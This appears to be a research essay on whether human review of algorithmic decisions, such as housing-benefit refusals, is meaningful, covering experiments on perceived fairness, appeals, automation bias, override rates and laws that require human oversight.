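The experiment most relevant to the housing-benefit applicant is *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022), in which 970 US adults imagined that their own application for benefits was being checked. They chose between two reviewers at a time, each either an algorithm or a government employee, and the employees varied in race, gender and training.

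On average, respondents were 10.3 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer who was a government employee than one that was an algorithm. The difference was larger among Black respondents (16.6 points) than among White respondents (11.6), so Black respondents did not generally prefer automation. They preferred Black employees to other employees by more than 10 points, but showed little preference between an algorithm and an employee who was not Black.

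The researchers had predicted that Black respondents would choose the algorithm in that situation, as Miller and Keiser's results suggested. Instead, distrust seems to have removed the reviewer's advantage without giving the algorithm one. The subgroup was small, so the study could have missed a moderate preference in either direction. Respondents were also choosing who would check an application for eligibility and completeness, which Gaozhao and his co-authors deliberately presented as a low-stakes task. People might fear a reviewer's prejudice more if the reviewer could cut off their help with rent.

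Women in this experiment preferred a government employee to an algorithm, whether the employee was a man or a woman. But women in the Health Code study leaned towards automation, so groups that distrust officials in one country may not distrust them in another.

Real refusal letters seldom state the caseworker's race. A Black applicant who reads that "a caseworker reviewed your claim" must guess it, perhaps from a name or the agency's reputation. Depending on what she guesses, the sentence could reassure her considerably or not at all.

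### Automation that people prefer can still treat them worse

People who choose a machine to avoid a biased official may wrongly assume that the machine will affect all groups equally. ProPublica's *Chicago’s Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* reports that the cameras are spread roughly evenly across the city's Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods. A camera can apply the same rule to every car and still penalise some groups more, for instance because they drive on wider roads that encourage speeding. A Black driver in Chicago who preferred a camera to a white officer might avoid being searched but still get more tickets than a white driver in another part of the city.

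## Can appeals or reasons replace a human signature?

An organisation can make algorithmic decisions acceptable without having a person oversee each one. It can have a person review only the decisions that applicants contest, or it can give each applicant the reasons. In a large German experiment, a specific reason raised the perceived fairness of an automated refusal about twice as much as a human signature did. Unlike a reason, an appeal can reverse a wrong decision, but only for applicants who make one.

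### Cost, effort and what the reviewer sees

| | Human signs every decision | Human reviews contested cases | Software decides and gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time depends on | Number of decisions | Number of appeals | Preparing and checking the reasons |
| Who has to act | The caseworker | The applicant | Nobody, since there is no review |
| What the reviewer sees | The file and the recommendation | The file and the applicant's objection | There is no reviewer |
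| When someone can fix an error | Before the refusal takes effect | Afterwards | Only if there is also an appeal |

For the housing-benefit applicant, the most important difference between a signature and an appeal is the information the reviewer has. A caseworker who signs the refusal sees the same payroll entry that the algorithm used. An appeal reviewer also hears from the applicant that she left the second job two months ago, and may get her final payslip. Applicants often know things about their own cases that aren't in any database.

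Appeals can also correct more errors per hour of review than checking every refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Reading every file properly takes 20 minutes each, or 333 hours in total, and corrects 80 errors. If the agency relies on appeals instead, 30 of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and so do 70 people whose refusals were right. These 100 appeals take half an hour each, or 50 hours in total. The reviewers again correct 80% of the errors they see, which is 24.

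The appeals take about two hours per corrected error, compared with about four for reading every file in full, but they leave 76 people wrongly refused instead of 20. A caseworker who glances at each file for a minute before signing needs only 17 hours, but would have to spot about a quarter of the errors to correct as many as the appeals do.

Much therefore depends on how many people appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about content removal. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal had not known how, and others had expected no reply. Losing housing benefit is more serious than losing a post, so benefit applicants have more reason to appeal, but they may also face more paperwork. Appealing is likely to be hardest for people with little time, money or knowledge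 of the system.

### What a signature is worth beside a reason

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, came close to measuring the value of a signature alone. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas to match the population on age, gender and education. Each participant read three refusals: an asylum seeker could not move to a reception centre in his sister's city, a mother could not get a bilingual daycare place near home, and a graduate could not start a master's degree in psychology.

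About half the participants received letters that closed with "Yours sincerely, Meyer". The rest received letters stating that the decision was completely automatic, without human involvement, and that the letter was valid without a signature. The signed letters didn't describe what Meyer had done, so the surname was the only sign of human involvement.

The letters also gave one of five levels of reasoning. In the university's case, they were:

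- No reason: the applicant cannot be admitted.
- Boilerplate: the decision follows the applicable regulations.
- General rule: admission requires a certain grade and a relevant degree.
- Counterfactual: the general rule, plus the information that she would have got in with 10 credit points in biological psychology instead of 8.
- Cause: the general rule, plus the information that her 8 credit points were too few.

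Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, each from 1 to 7. The table shows the average of the two ratings. Because of rounding, a gap can differ by 0.01 from the difference between the ratings beside it.

| Reason in the letter | Signed | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Boilerplate | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
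| General rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Counterfactual | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.21 |
| Cause | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

When the letter gave no reason, a signature raised ratings by 0.56 points. Adding a counterfactual or a cause to the automated letter raised them by 1.1 or 1.2 points. An automated letter with either specific reason scored well above a signed letter with no reason, and no worse than a signed letter with boilerplate or a general rule. On these ratings, an agency that could provide only a caseworker's signature or a specific reason would do better to give the reason.

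The signature still had some value when both letters gave the same specific reason. The remaining gap was statistically significant for counterfactuals (p = 0.021) and narrowly missed significance for causes (p = 0.059). It was only 0.06 to 0.08 points for the university, but 0.26 to 0.36 for daycare. The gap of about 0.2 for the asylum seeker was not significant. Henning and Langenbach describe this gap as effectively closed, but the data are also consistent with a modest preference for the signed letter.

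The comparison may somewhat overstate the value of the signature. The automated letter said that no human was involved, while the signed letter didn't say how the decision was made. Some participants may have reacted more to that statement than to the missing name, much as Waldman and Martin's respondents may have reacted to being told explicitly that there was no oversight.

Boilerplate reasons raised the rating of automated letters by about 0.3 points and of signed letters by about 0.4, although they contained nothing about the applicant's case. In the university's signed letters, boilerplate scored about as well as the specific reasons. An agency can therefore give reasons in name only, just as it can review files in name only, and still gain some perceived fairness.

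These decisions were also easy to explain. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that they chose cases in which clear criteria led directly to the outcome. Such a simple reason might be harder to give when officials have more discretion or software combines hundreds of variables. Developers often propose counterfactuals for complex software because these don't require explaining how it works internally. Participants in this experiment rated counterfactuals about as fair as causes overall, but significantly less fair for daycare. The daycare counterfactual told the mother she could have got a place by considering centres further away, which she may have taken as a criticism of her choice.

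### Does the offer of an appeal win acceptance?

In the bank loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, an appeal raised perceived fairness but human oversight did not. The choices of job seekers studied by Wang and colleagues imply that they would find a system in which AI decides alone but offers both an explanation and an appeal about as attractive as one in which AI makes suggestions and a human makes every decision. This assumes that the effects simply add up.

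Who hears the appeal may matter less than how the organisation conducts it. In a 2022 study, Lyons and co-authors found that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who the reviewer was. This ranking, like the one in the University of Exeter's experiment, depends partly on the options that researchers offer. But speed has practical value to someone whose rent is due, and an agency needs enough available reviewers to provide it.

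A human signature can also win acceptance with little effort, as the brief judicial reviews did in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. None of these experiments compared all three arrangements directly, so we can't use them to rank the arrangements precisely. They do suggest that an agency has several ways to make automated decisions more acceptable and doesn't need a human in every case to do so.

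### Procedures built for human error

Policy debates have nevertheless tended to favour human review in its traditional form. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed responses to the Australian government's 2019 proposal for AI ethics principles, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Of the 116 published submissions, 65 discussed contesting decisions or obtaining redress.

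Most submissions envisaged the procedures that already exist for contesting human decisions, such as a review by the same organisation or a complaint to an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Several asked for a human reviewer. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wanted a right to human review even when a person had made the final decision with an algorithm's help. Few considered whether the existing procedures suited algorithmic decisions.

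Lyons and colleagues object that governments designed these procedures to deal with human errors and biases. If one official is tired or prejudiced, a second is a useful check because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. An algorithm's mistake, however, may recur in every similar case. A second official who consults the same payroll database will also see two jobs, unless the applicant supplies something new.

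It is also unclear what an appeal reviewer should examine. Checking the input data would reveal the outdated payroll entry, but not a fault in how the algorithm weighs its data. *Designing for Contestation* describes how Australian law divides this work between different bodies. A merits reviewer considers the facts, law and policy and can make a fresh decision. A court conducting judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful, and can order the original decision-maker to decide again. If that decision-maker is software and nobody changes its data or rules, the applicant could win in court and then receive the same refusal.

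Australia's "robo-debt" system shows that individual appeals may do little to fix a general fault. For four years, the government used software to compare welfare payments with tax returns and raise debts automatically. It sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. Many people did not contest their debts, but some appealed to a tribunal and won. According to Lyons and colleagues, the tribunal overturned debts because of faults in the system itself, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund what people had paid only after a class action.

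The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Lyons and colleagues cite, found that governments had used the existence of an appeals process to resist oversight and reform. An organisation that relies on appeals therefore also needs someone to look for patterns in the appeals and audit uncontested decisions. Several submitters asked for independent oversight of this kind because they thought it unfair to leave the work to the people harmed.

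The submissions favor human review, but they don't establish whether that preference is a mistake. Lyons and colleagues suggest that people may prefer familiar procedures or struggle to imagine others, but also accept that the existing procedures might be the best available. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are better evidence of policy thinking than of what people affected by decisions want.

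### Reasons that help someone appeal

A right to appeal is of little use to someone who can't find out what went wrong. The school district in Houston, Texas, used software to evaluate teachers and ended some contracts because of its scores. The company that designed it treated its methods as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this violated their constitutional rights, because they had too little information to challenge the dismissals meaningfully.

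A reason that makes a decision seem fair won't necessarily help anyone challenge it. Suppose the housing-benefit letter gave the applicant a counterfactual, that she would have qualified if she had earned 200 a month less. She might conclude that her one job paid too much. If the letter instead gave the cause and said that her combined pay from two jobs was over the limit, she would see the mistake at once. Participants in the German experiment rated the two kinds of reason about equally fair, but only the cause would reliably have helped her challenge the decision.

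*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a related distinction between recourse, which concerns what a person could change to get a better result, and contestability, which concerns information she could use to demand that an organisation revoke its decision. A person who was wrongly refused needs information for contesting the decision. Advice to earn less would be useless to the housing-benefit applicant, who was already entitled to the money.

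Australian law comes closer to giving the housing-benefit applicant what she needs. Someone entitled to appeal against a government decision can request a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings on important facts, the evidence for them, and the reasons for the decision. Her statement would name the second job and identify the payroll database as the source. An agency could produce this statement automatically when a decision follows clear rules. Lyons and colleagues doubt that this would be easy for an opaque algorithm.

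Adding a human signature can make a decision harder to explain. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that when a human has the final say, the applicant also needs to understand how that person used the algorithm's recommendation. A caseworker who simply followed the recommendation may have no separate reason to offer.

Reasons may discourage appeals. Lyons and colleagues warn that an organisation could in theory word an explanation to make people less likely to contest a decision. The German experiment didn't measure whether participants would have appealed, but boilerplate reasons made the refusals seem fairer without giving anyone grounds to appeal. If they also made wrongly refused applicants less inclined to appeal, the agency would gain acceptance at those applicants' expense.

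An agency that only wants applicants to accept its decisions can therefore get much of that acceptance by giving a specific reason, without involving a caseworker. To give applicants a remedy as well, it has to tell them which facts the decision relied on and offer a prompt appeal to someone who can examine new evidence and change the result. An appeal doesn't help people who never file one. A caseworker who signs every letter could help them, but only by noticing errors they haven't pointed out.

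## Do human reviewers correct the algorithm?

Human reviewers correct some of an algorithm's errors, but not reliably. In experiments, they often leave wrong recommendations in place and sometimes change right ones to wrong ones. The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline whose staff could look up the records behind a faulty score.

When an algorithm refuses housing benefit because of a wrong payroll entry, the caseworker who signs the refusal could miss the error in two ways. The file might contain a resignation letter that contradicts the entry, and the caseworker might trust the algorithm anyway. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Or the file might contain nothing that contradicts the entry, in which case even a sceptical caseworker would probably sign. Telling staff to be more critical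 might help with the first problem, but the second requires new information.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

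| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. These error rates don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong unusually often.

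The radiologists might have deferred just as much to a human colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had, before giving their own mark.

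In the harsh version, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 points away when it came from the AI, a difference of about 14 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

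Most of the remaining unfairness had nothing to do with AI. The original mark was three points too low, and teachers left nearly half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. They did worse with the lenient mark, ending up 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair mark whichever label they saw. People seem to anchor on the answer they are shown, so caseworkers who check a colleague's refusal may have much the same weakness as those who check an algorithm's.

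The task was also easier than most real reviews. A teacher could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, whereas the benefit caseworker sees nothing on screen to show that the payroll entry is wrong. Goulas and colleagues note that in practice, ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could lead people either to rely more on AI or to use their own judgement.

Reviewers also correct less when correcting takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The experiment varied the effort by requiring some participants to supply the correction themselves (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025). In many offices, reviewers can similarly approve a recommendation with one click but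 have to fill in a form to reject it.

### Spotting the errors of a more accurate system

Even a diligent and unbiased reviewer can find it hard to tell when an algorithm that is usually right has made a mistake. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, illustrates this with an imaginary medical system, DocBot, that is correct in 90 per cent of cases, while doctors are correct in 80 per cent.

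Suppose DocBot and the doctor each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients, and their errors are unrelated. DocBot gets 100 wrong. The doctor gets 80 of those right but gets 180 of the other 900 wrong, so DocBot is right in 180 of their 260 disagreements. If the doctor overrode DocBot every time they disagreed, the number of errors would double from 100 to 200.

Assuming that their errors are unrelated affects the number of disagreements, but not who wins more of them. For yes-or-no answers,

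cases only the doctor gets right − cases only DocBot gets right = doctor's total correct − DocBot's total correct

Here the difference is 800 − 900, or −100, however much their errors overlap. Whenever two parties differ in accuracy, the less accurate one is wrong in most of their disagreements. The doctor can still improve on DocBot by overriding it selectively. Overriding it in exactly the right 80 cases would cut the errors to 20, but the doctor would have to know when their own judgement is better.

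People are often bad at correcting algorithms, according to the largest review of experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

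The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI alone was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People advised by AI |
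|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people using the AI are 14 points more accurate than unaided people but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. An agency that gives its caseworkers an algorithm should make the first comparison, while one that adds a person to sign off on an automated system's decisions should make the second.

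Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Results varied widely around the averages, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. There are also reasons to have a reviewer besides average performance. For example, an organisation might accept a few more small errors if the reviewer reliably stopped the worst ones.

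In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova report no sign that human reviewers act as an emergency brake on the algorithm. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted how well other people had done in a maths test from short personal profiles. They could choose help from a statistical model's estimate or a human's. The two estimates were almost identical for each profile, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

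When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they reported more confidence in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than ones with small errors, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to make smaller changes.

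The students probably couldn't recognise a large error, because a profile that misled the model would tend to mislead them too, and they had nothing else to consult. Sele and Chugunova accept that the result may depend on the reviewer's expertise and the algorithm's reliability. Still, the option to intervene made people more willing to use the model but made the outcome worse.

Amateurs in an earlier experiment had similar trouble judging accuracy. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay. A risk score improved predictions under almost every condition, but participants could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. They also did not rely on the score more when it performed better. Green later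 criticised laws that mandate human oversight, arguing that people can't do what these laws require.

### Doctors and language models

Experiments with language models have produced similar results, at least in medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial report, summarises two earlier randomised trials of GPT-4. In the first, access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. In the second, access modestly improved how doctors managed patients' care.

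Incorrect AI advice can lead doctors into error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias towards a state-of-the-art language model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any advice.

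GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the best models are now much more capable. A better model makes fewer errors for a reviewer to miss. But if it also performs better than the reviewer, the pattern in the meta-analysis suggests that the reviewer's changes will do more harm than good. The remaining errors may also be harder to check, and people defer more to AI when checking is harder.

### Hotline staff who resisted wrong scores

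Evidence from real work is more favourable in one important case, a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call and decide whether the county should investigate. The screening tool sometimes showed them wrong scores because a glitch had fed it wrong inputs.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores afterwards and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff did not follow the tool blindly, since calls with the same displayed score led to investigations at different rates depending on the correct score. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest.

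The investigations supported these choices. In the same range of displayed scores, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, but only 15 per cent of the others. These results matter because the "correct" score is itself only a prediction, and they show that staff were doing more than guessing what the tool should have displayed.

The hotline staff used the tool's score but did not let it decide every case. Of the cases that the tool scored, or would have scored, as highest-risk, they sent 58 per cent for investigation before it was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards.

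They were less successful with scores that were too high. Staff investigated overestimated families noticeably less often only when the scores were in the highest range. The tool labelled the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls with this label and 57 per cent of those that had received it by mistake. Review therefore did more for children whose risk the tool had missed than for families it had wrongly flagged, whose position is closer to that of the benefit applicant.

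De-Arteaga and colleagues believe access to other information was a key reason the staff succeeded. Staff had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which were still correct when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired later might not have that experience, and the researchers could not test whether they would do as well.

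The housing-benefit caseworker is in a worse position because the record itself is wrong, so checking it would only appear to confirm the mistake. Earlier studies also suggest that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on a machine, and a caseworker with two hundred files to clear has little time to check other sources.

### Reviewers who override often

Hotline staff changed their decisions most when the score was least accurate. Other reviewers often depart from an algorithm without correcting it, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found in an experiment on discrimination with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a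 game that measured whether they repaid money they had been lent. They then trained AI models to predict how well each person would do.

The professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

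The warning did not change how far the professionals followed the advice. They were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one, and the advice changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The professionals often went against the AI, so automation bias does not describe their behaviour well. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this pattern algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. The professionals partly overrode the AI to suit their own preferences, but its ratings still shifted their choices towards the applicants it favoured. A company could therefore truthfully report that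 its staff rejected nearly half of such recommendations, even though the AI's discrimination still affected their decisions.

Some of the 13 professionals who took part in follow-up interviews or workshops thought they should represent their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The experiment also gave them a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI, since most of them would have earned more by complying fully with either AI than they did by making their own choices.

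Judges also often override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied made overrides no better than random ones, while a minority beat the algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes what seems to separate the two groups. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. Both groups could see facts that the algorithm lacked, and the better judges seem to have used the more relevant ones. This explanation is tentative because the study included only 62 judges.

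The review offers little evidence that judges simply obey algorithms. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. Judges may resist automation bias better than other reviewers because they must answer publicly for their decisions, and studies have found that such accountability reduces this bias.

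That trial tested how seeing a score affects judges' decisions. An analysis of the same experiment by Ben-Michael and colleagues suggests that following the score's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than judges made without it, mainly by requiring cash bail when it was not needed. Leaving the final decision to a judge probably spared some defendants in that court an unnecessary bail payment.

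### How much an override rate reveals

Reviewers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors, as the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations showed, even when they change few decisions. If an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer changes 20, between 30 and 70 errors remain, depending on how many of the changed decisions were wrong.

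| The 20 decisions changed | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All were errors | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Half were errors | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Picked at random | about 1 | about 19 | about 68 |

The override rate is 2 per cent in every row, so it can't by itself prove or disprove rubber-stamping.

A reviewer can't have fixed more errors than the number of decisions they changed. If the algorithm made 50 errors and the reviewer changed 20 decisions, at least 30 errors remain. When an audit has established how often the algorithm is wrong, a low override rate can therefore show that reviewers are missing errors, but a high rate can't show that they are catching them.

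Poland's job centres had one of the lowest documented rates of correction. Between 2014 and 2019, software there sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for, and those in the third could get very little. Staff had the final say, but they accepted the automatic profile in 99.4 per cent of cases, according to a 2015 report cited in *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues. By another count, they corrected fewer than 4 per cent.

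Staff accepted 99.4 per cent of the profiles, which means they changed 6 in every 1,000. If 50 in 1,000 were wrong, staff left at least 44 of those in place. The exact number of wrong profiles is unknown, but the formula was not a careful estimate of anyone's prospects, because the ministry had adjusted it so that fixed shares of the unemployed would fall into each profile.

Automation bias doesn't fully explain the low rate, because staff accepted some profiles they knew were wrong, as Delobelle and colleagues point out. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the system recorded every override, staff had to justify a choice only if it differed from the system's, and the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Such obstacles don't always stop staff from disagreeing. The Allegheny hotline staff declined a third of the investigations labelled as mandatory, even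 though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

The Polish figure also leaves out some of the staff's influence. The software scored the answers to 24 questions, and staff entered 16 of those answers after interviewing the person. They could choose a different answer to change the profile the computer would recommend, and then accept the recommendation. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. Others treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker. The official statistics would count both as agreement with the algorithm.

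In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the tool because of how that law regulated personal data, not because staff had rarely disagreed with the computer. The government stopped using the tool the following year.

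## Does nominal review lend legitimacy that has not been earned?

Poland's government could say truthfully that job-centre staff had the final say over each person's profile, even though they almost always accepted the computer's results. Critics of nominal review object that such a statement can win acceptance for a system that doesn't deserve it. Their argument has four steps:

1. People accept an algorithm's decision more readily if they know that a human took part.
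2. How readily they accept it depends only weakly on what the human did.
3. The human often corrects few of the algorithm's errors.
4. An organisation can therefore gain acceptance for a flawed algorithm without improving it.

### How strong the argument is

There is fairly good evidence that a visible human raises acceptance of court and government decisions, but the evidence elsewhere is mixed. In Henning and Langenbach's German experiment, just a surname at the end of an unexplained refusal made it seem fairer. But staff review made almost no difference to the Mechanical Turk workers, and officials' involvement made Chinese quarantine decisions seem less reasonable.

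The claim that acceptance depends only weakly on the reviewer's work rests mostly on the court experiments, in which a judge's brief review closed the fairness gap. Those experiments were large, but participants in the police, schools and refugee experiment gave officials some credit for analysing every case.

The claim that reviewers are unreliable is the best-supported step in the argument against nominal review, with more than a hundred experiments behind it. But unreliable reviewers can still be useful, as the Allegheny hotline staff were, so a critic has to examine how reviewers perform in the organisation concerned.

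Even if the first three steps are right, they show only that an organisation could gain unearned acceptance. The people who rated imaginary judges were not subject to decisions by the radiologists or hotline staff in other studies, and none of these studies measured both how far people accepted a system and how many errors its reviewers corrected. The argument also matters in practice only if acceptance reduces the pressure to fix the algorithm.

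### Laws that rely on a reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that human oversight does reduce this pressure, and that lawmakers have encouraged it. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, 8 were official guidance, and 10 concerned either criminal risk scores or the Allegheny screening tool, both controversial. The documents took three approaches.

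| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | Adding a nominal human can avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms in harmful ways |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The documents don't define it precisely, and its usual components rarely improve decisions |

Green finds two flaws in these policies. People mostly can't oversee algorithms as the policies expect, and the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms while letting agency leaders and vendors avoid responsibility. The evidence for poor oversight is much like the research on reviewers' performance described earlier. Green supports the claim about legitimacy with reasoning and examples, but didn't measure whether the policies reassured anyone. The experiments on perceived fairness provide some of that missing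 evidence.

The argument is that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when people override it often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Adding a reviewer instead makes the agency appear to control quality while the fault remains. For example, a rule that caseworkers must sign housing-benefit refusals might satisfy a regulator even if the payroll database still lists jobs that people have left.

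The loophole in laws on "solely automated" decisions is narrower than their wording suggests. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the UK regulator has said the same of rubber-stamping. But to enforce this, a regulator needs to know what reviewers do in practice.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they rely on anyone to oversee it. An agency would first show in writing that the use isn't inherently unacceptable, that the decision suits fixed rules, and that the algorithm was accurate and fair in tests. If staff were to review the output, the agency would also need evidence that they could do so effectively, from experiments first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. If the housing-benefit agency checked the payroll data at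 the start, it could prevent the same error in every affected case.

Colorado has adopted a more limited version of this burden of proof for hiring. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that rules due to take effect in January 2027 presume that an AI score influenced a decision if the employer saw it while deciding. An employer who disagrees has to produce evidence.

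One weakness of Green's proposal is that the people who approve the plan may be reassured as easily as everyone else. A city councillor who reads that "a caseworker makes the final decision" might ask no more questions than an applicant would. The requirement for experimental evidence is therefore at least as important as the vote.

Green also argues that good review can lend legitimacy to a system that should not exist. If officers corrected every false match from a facial recognition system, critics of mass surveillance would still object, but would find it harder to persuade others. Abiri similarly argues that appeals on social media platforms can legitimise how a company moderates speech without showing why the company should hold that power. Improving review would not resolve this objection, because it applies even when reviewers perform well.

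### What the affected person sees

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish whether a human appears to take part in a decision from whether one really does, which gives four combinations. They count a person as really taking part if that person has some meaningful influence over the individual case.

| | A human has influence | No human has influence |
|---|---|---|
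| **A human appears to be involved** | A doctor uses a scan to help diagnose a patient | A motor-vehicle clerk refuses to register a car and can't make exceptions |
| **No human appears to be involved** | A moderator removes a social media post, but the user thinks software did it | An open lottery allocates a benefit |

They call the clerk's case "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design feature that has outlived its original function, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. The clerk turns a driver away because the insurance card is on a phone instead of on paper. The driver sees a person and naturally starts to argue, but the clerk has no power to agree. In the moderator's case, a person made the mistake, but the user blames software.

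Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also think nominal review harms democracy, because voters can't easily debate whether to automate a type of decision if it doesn't look automated.

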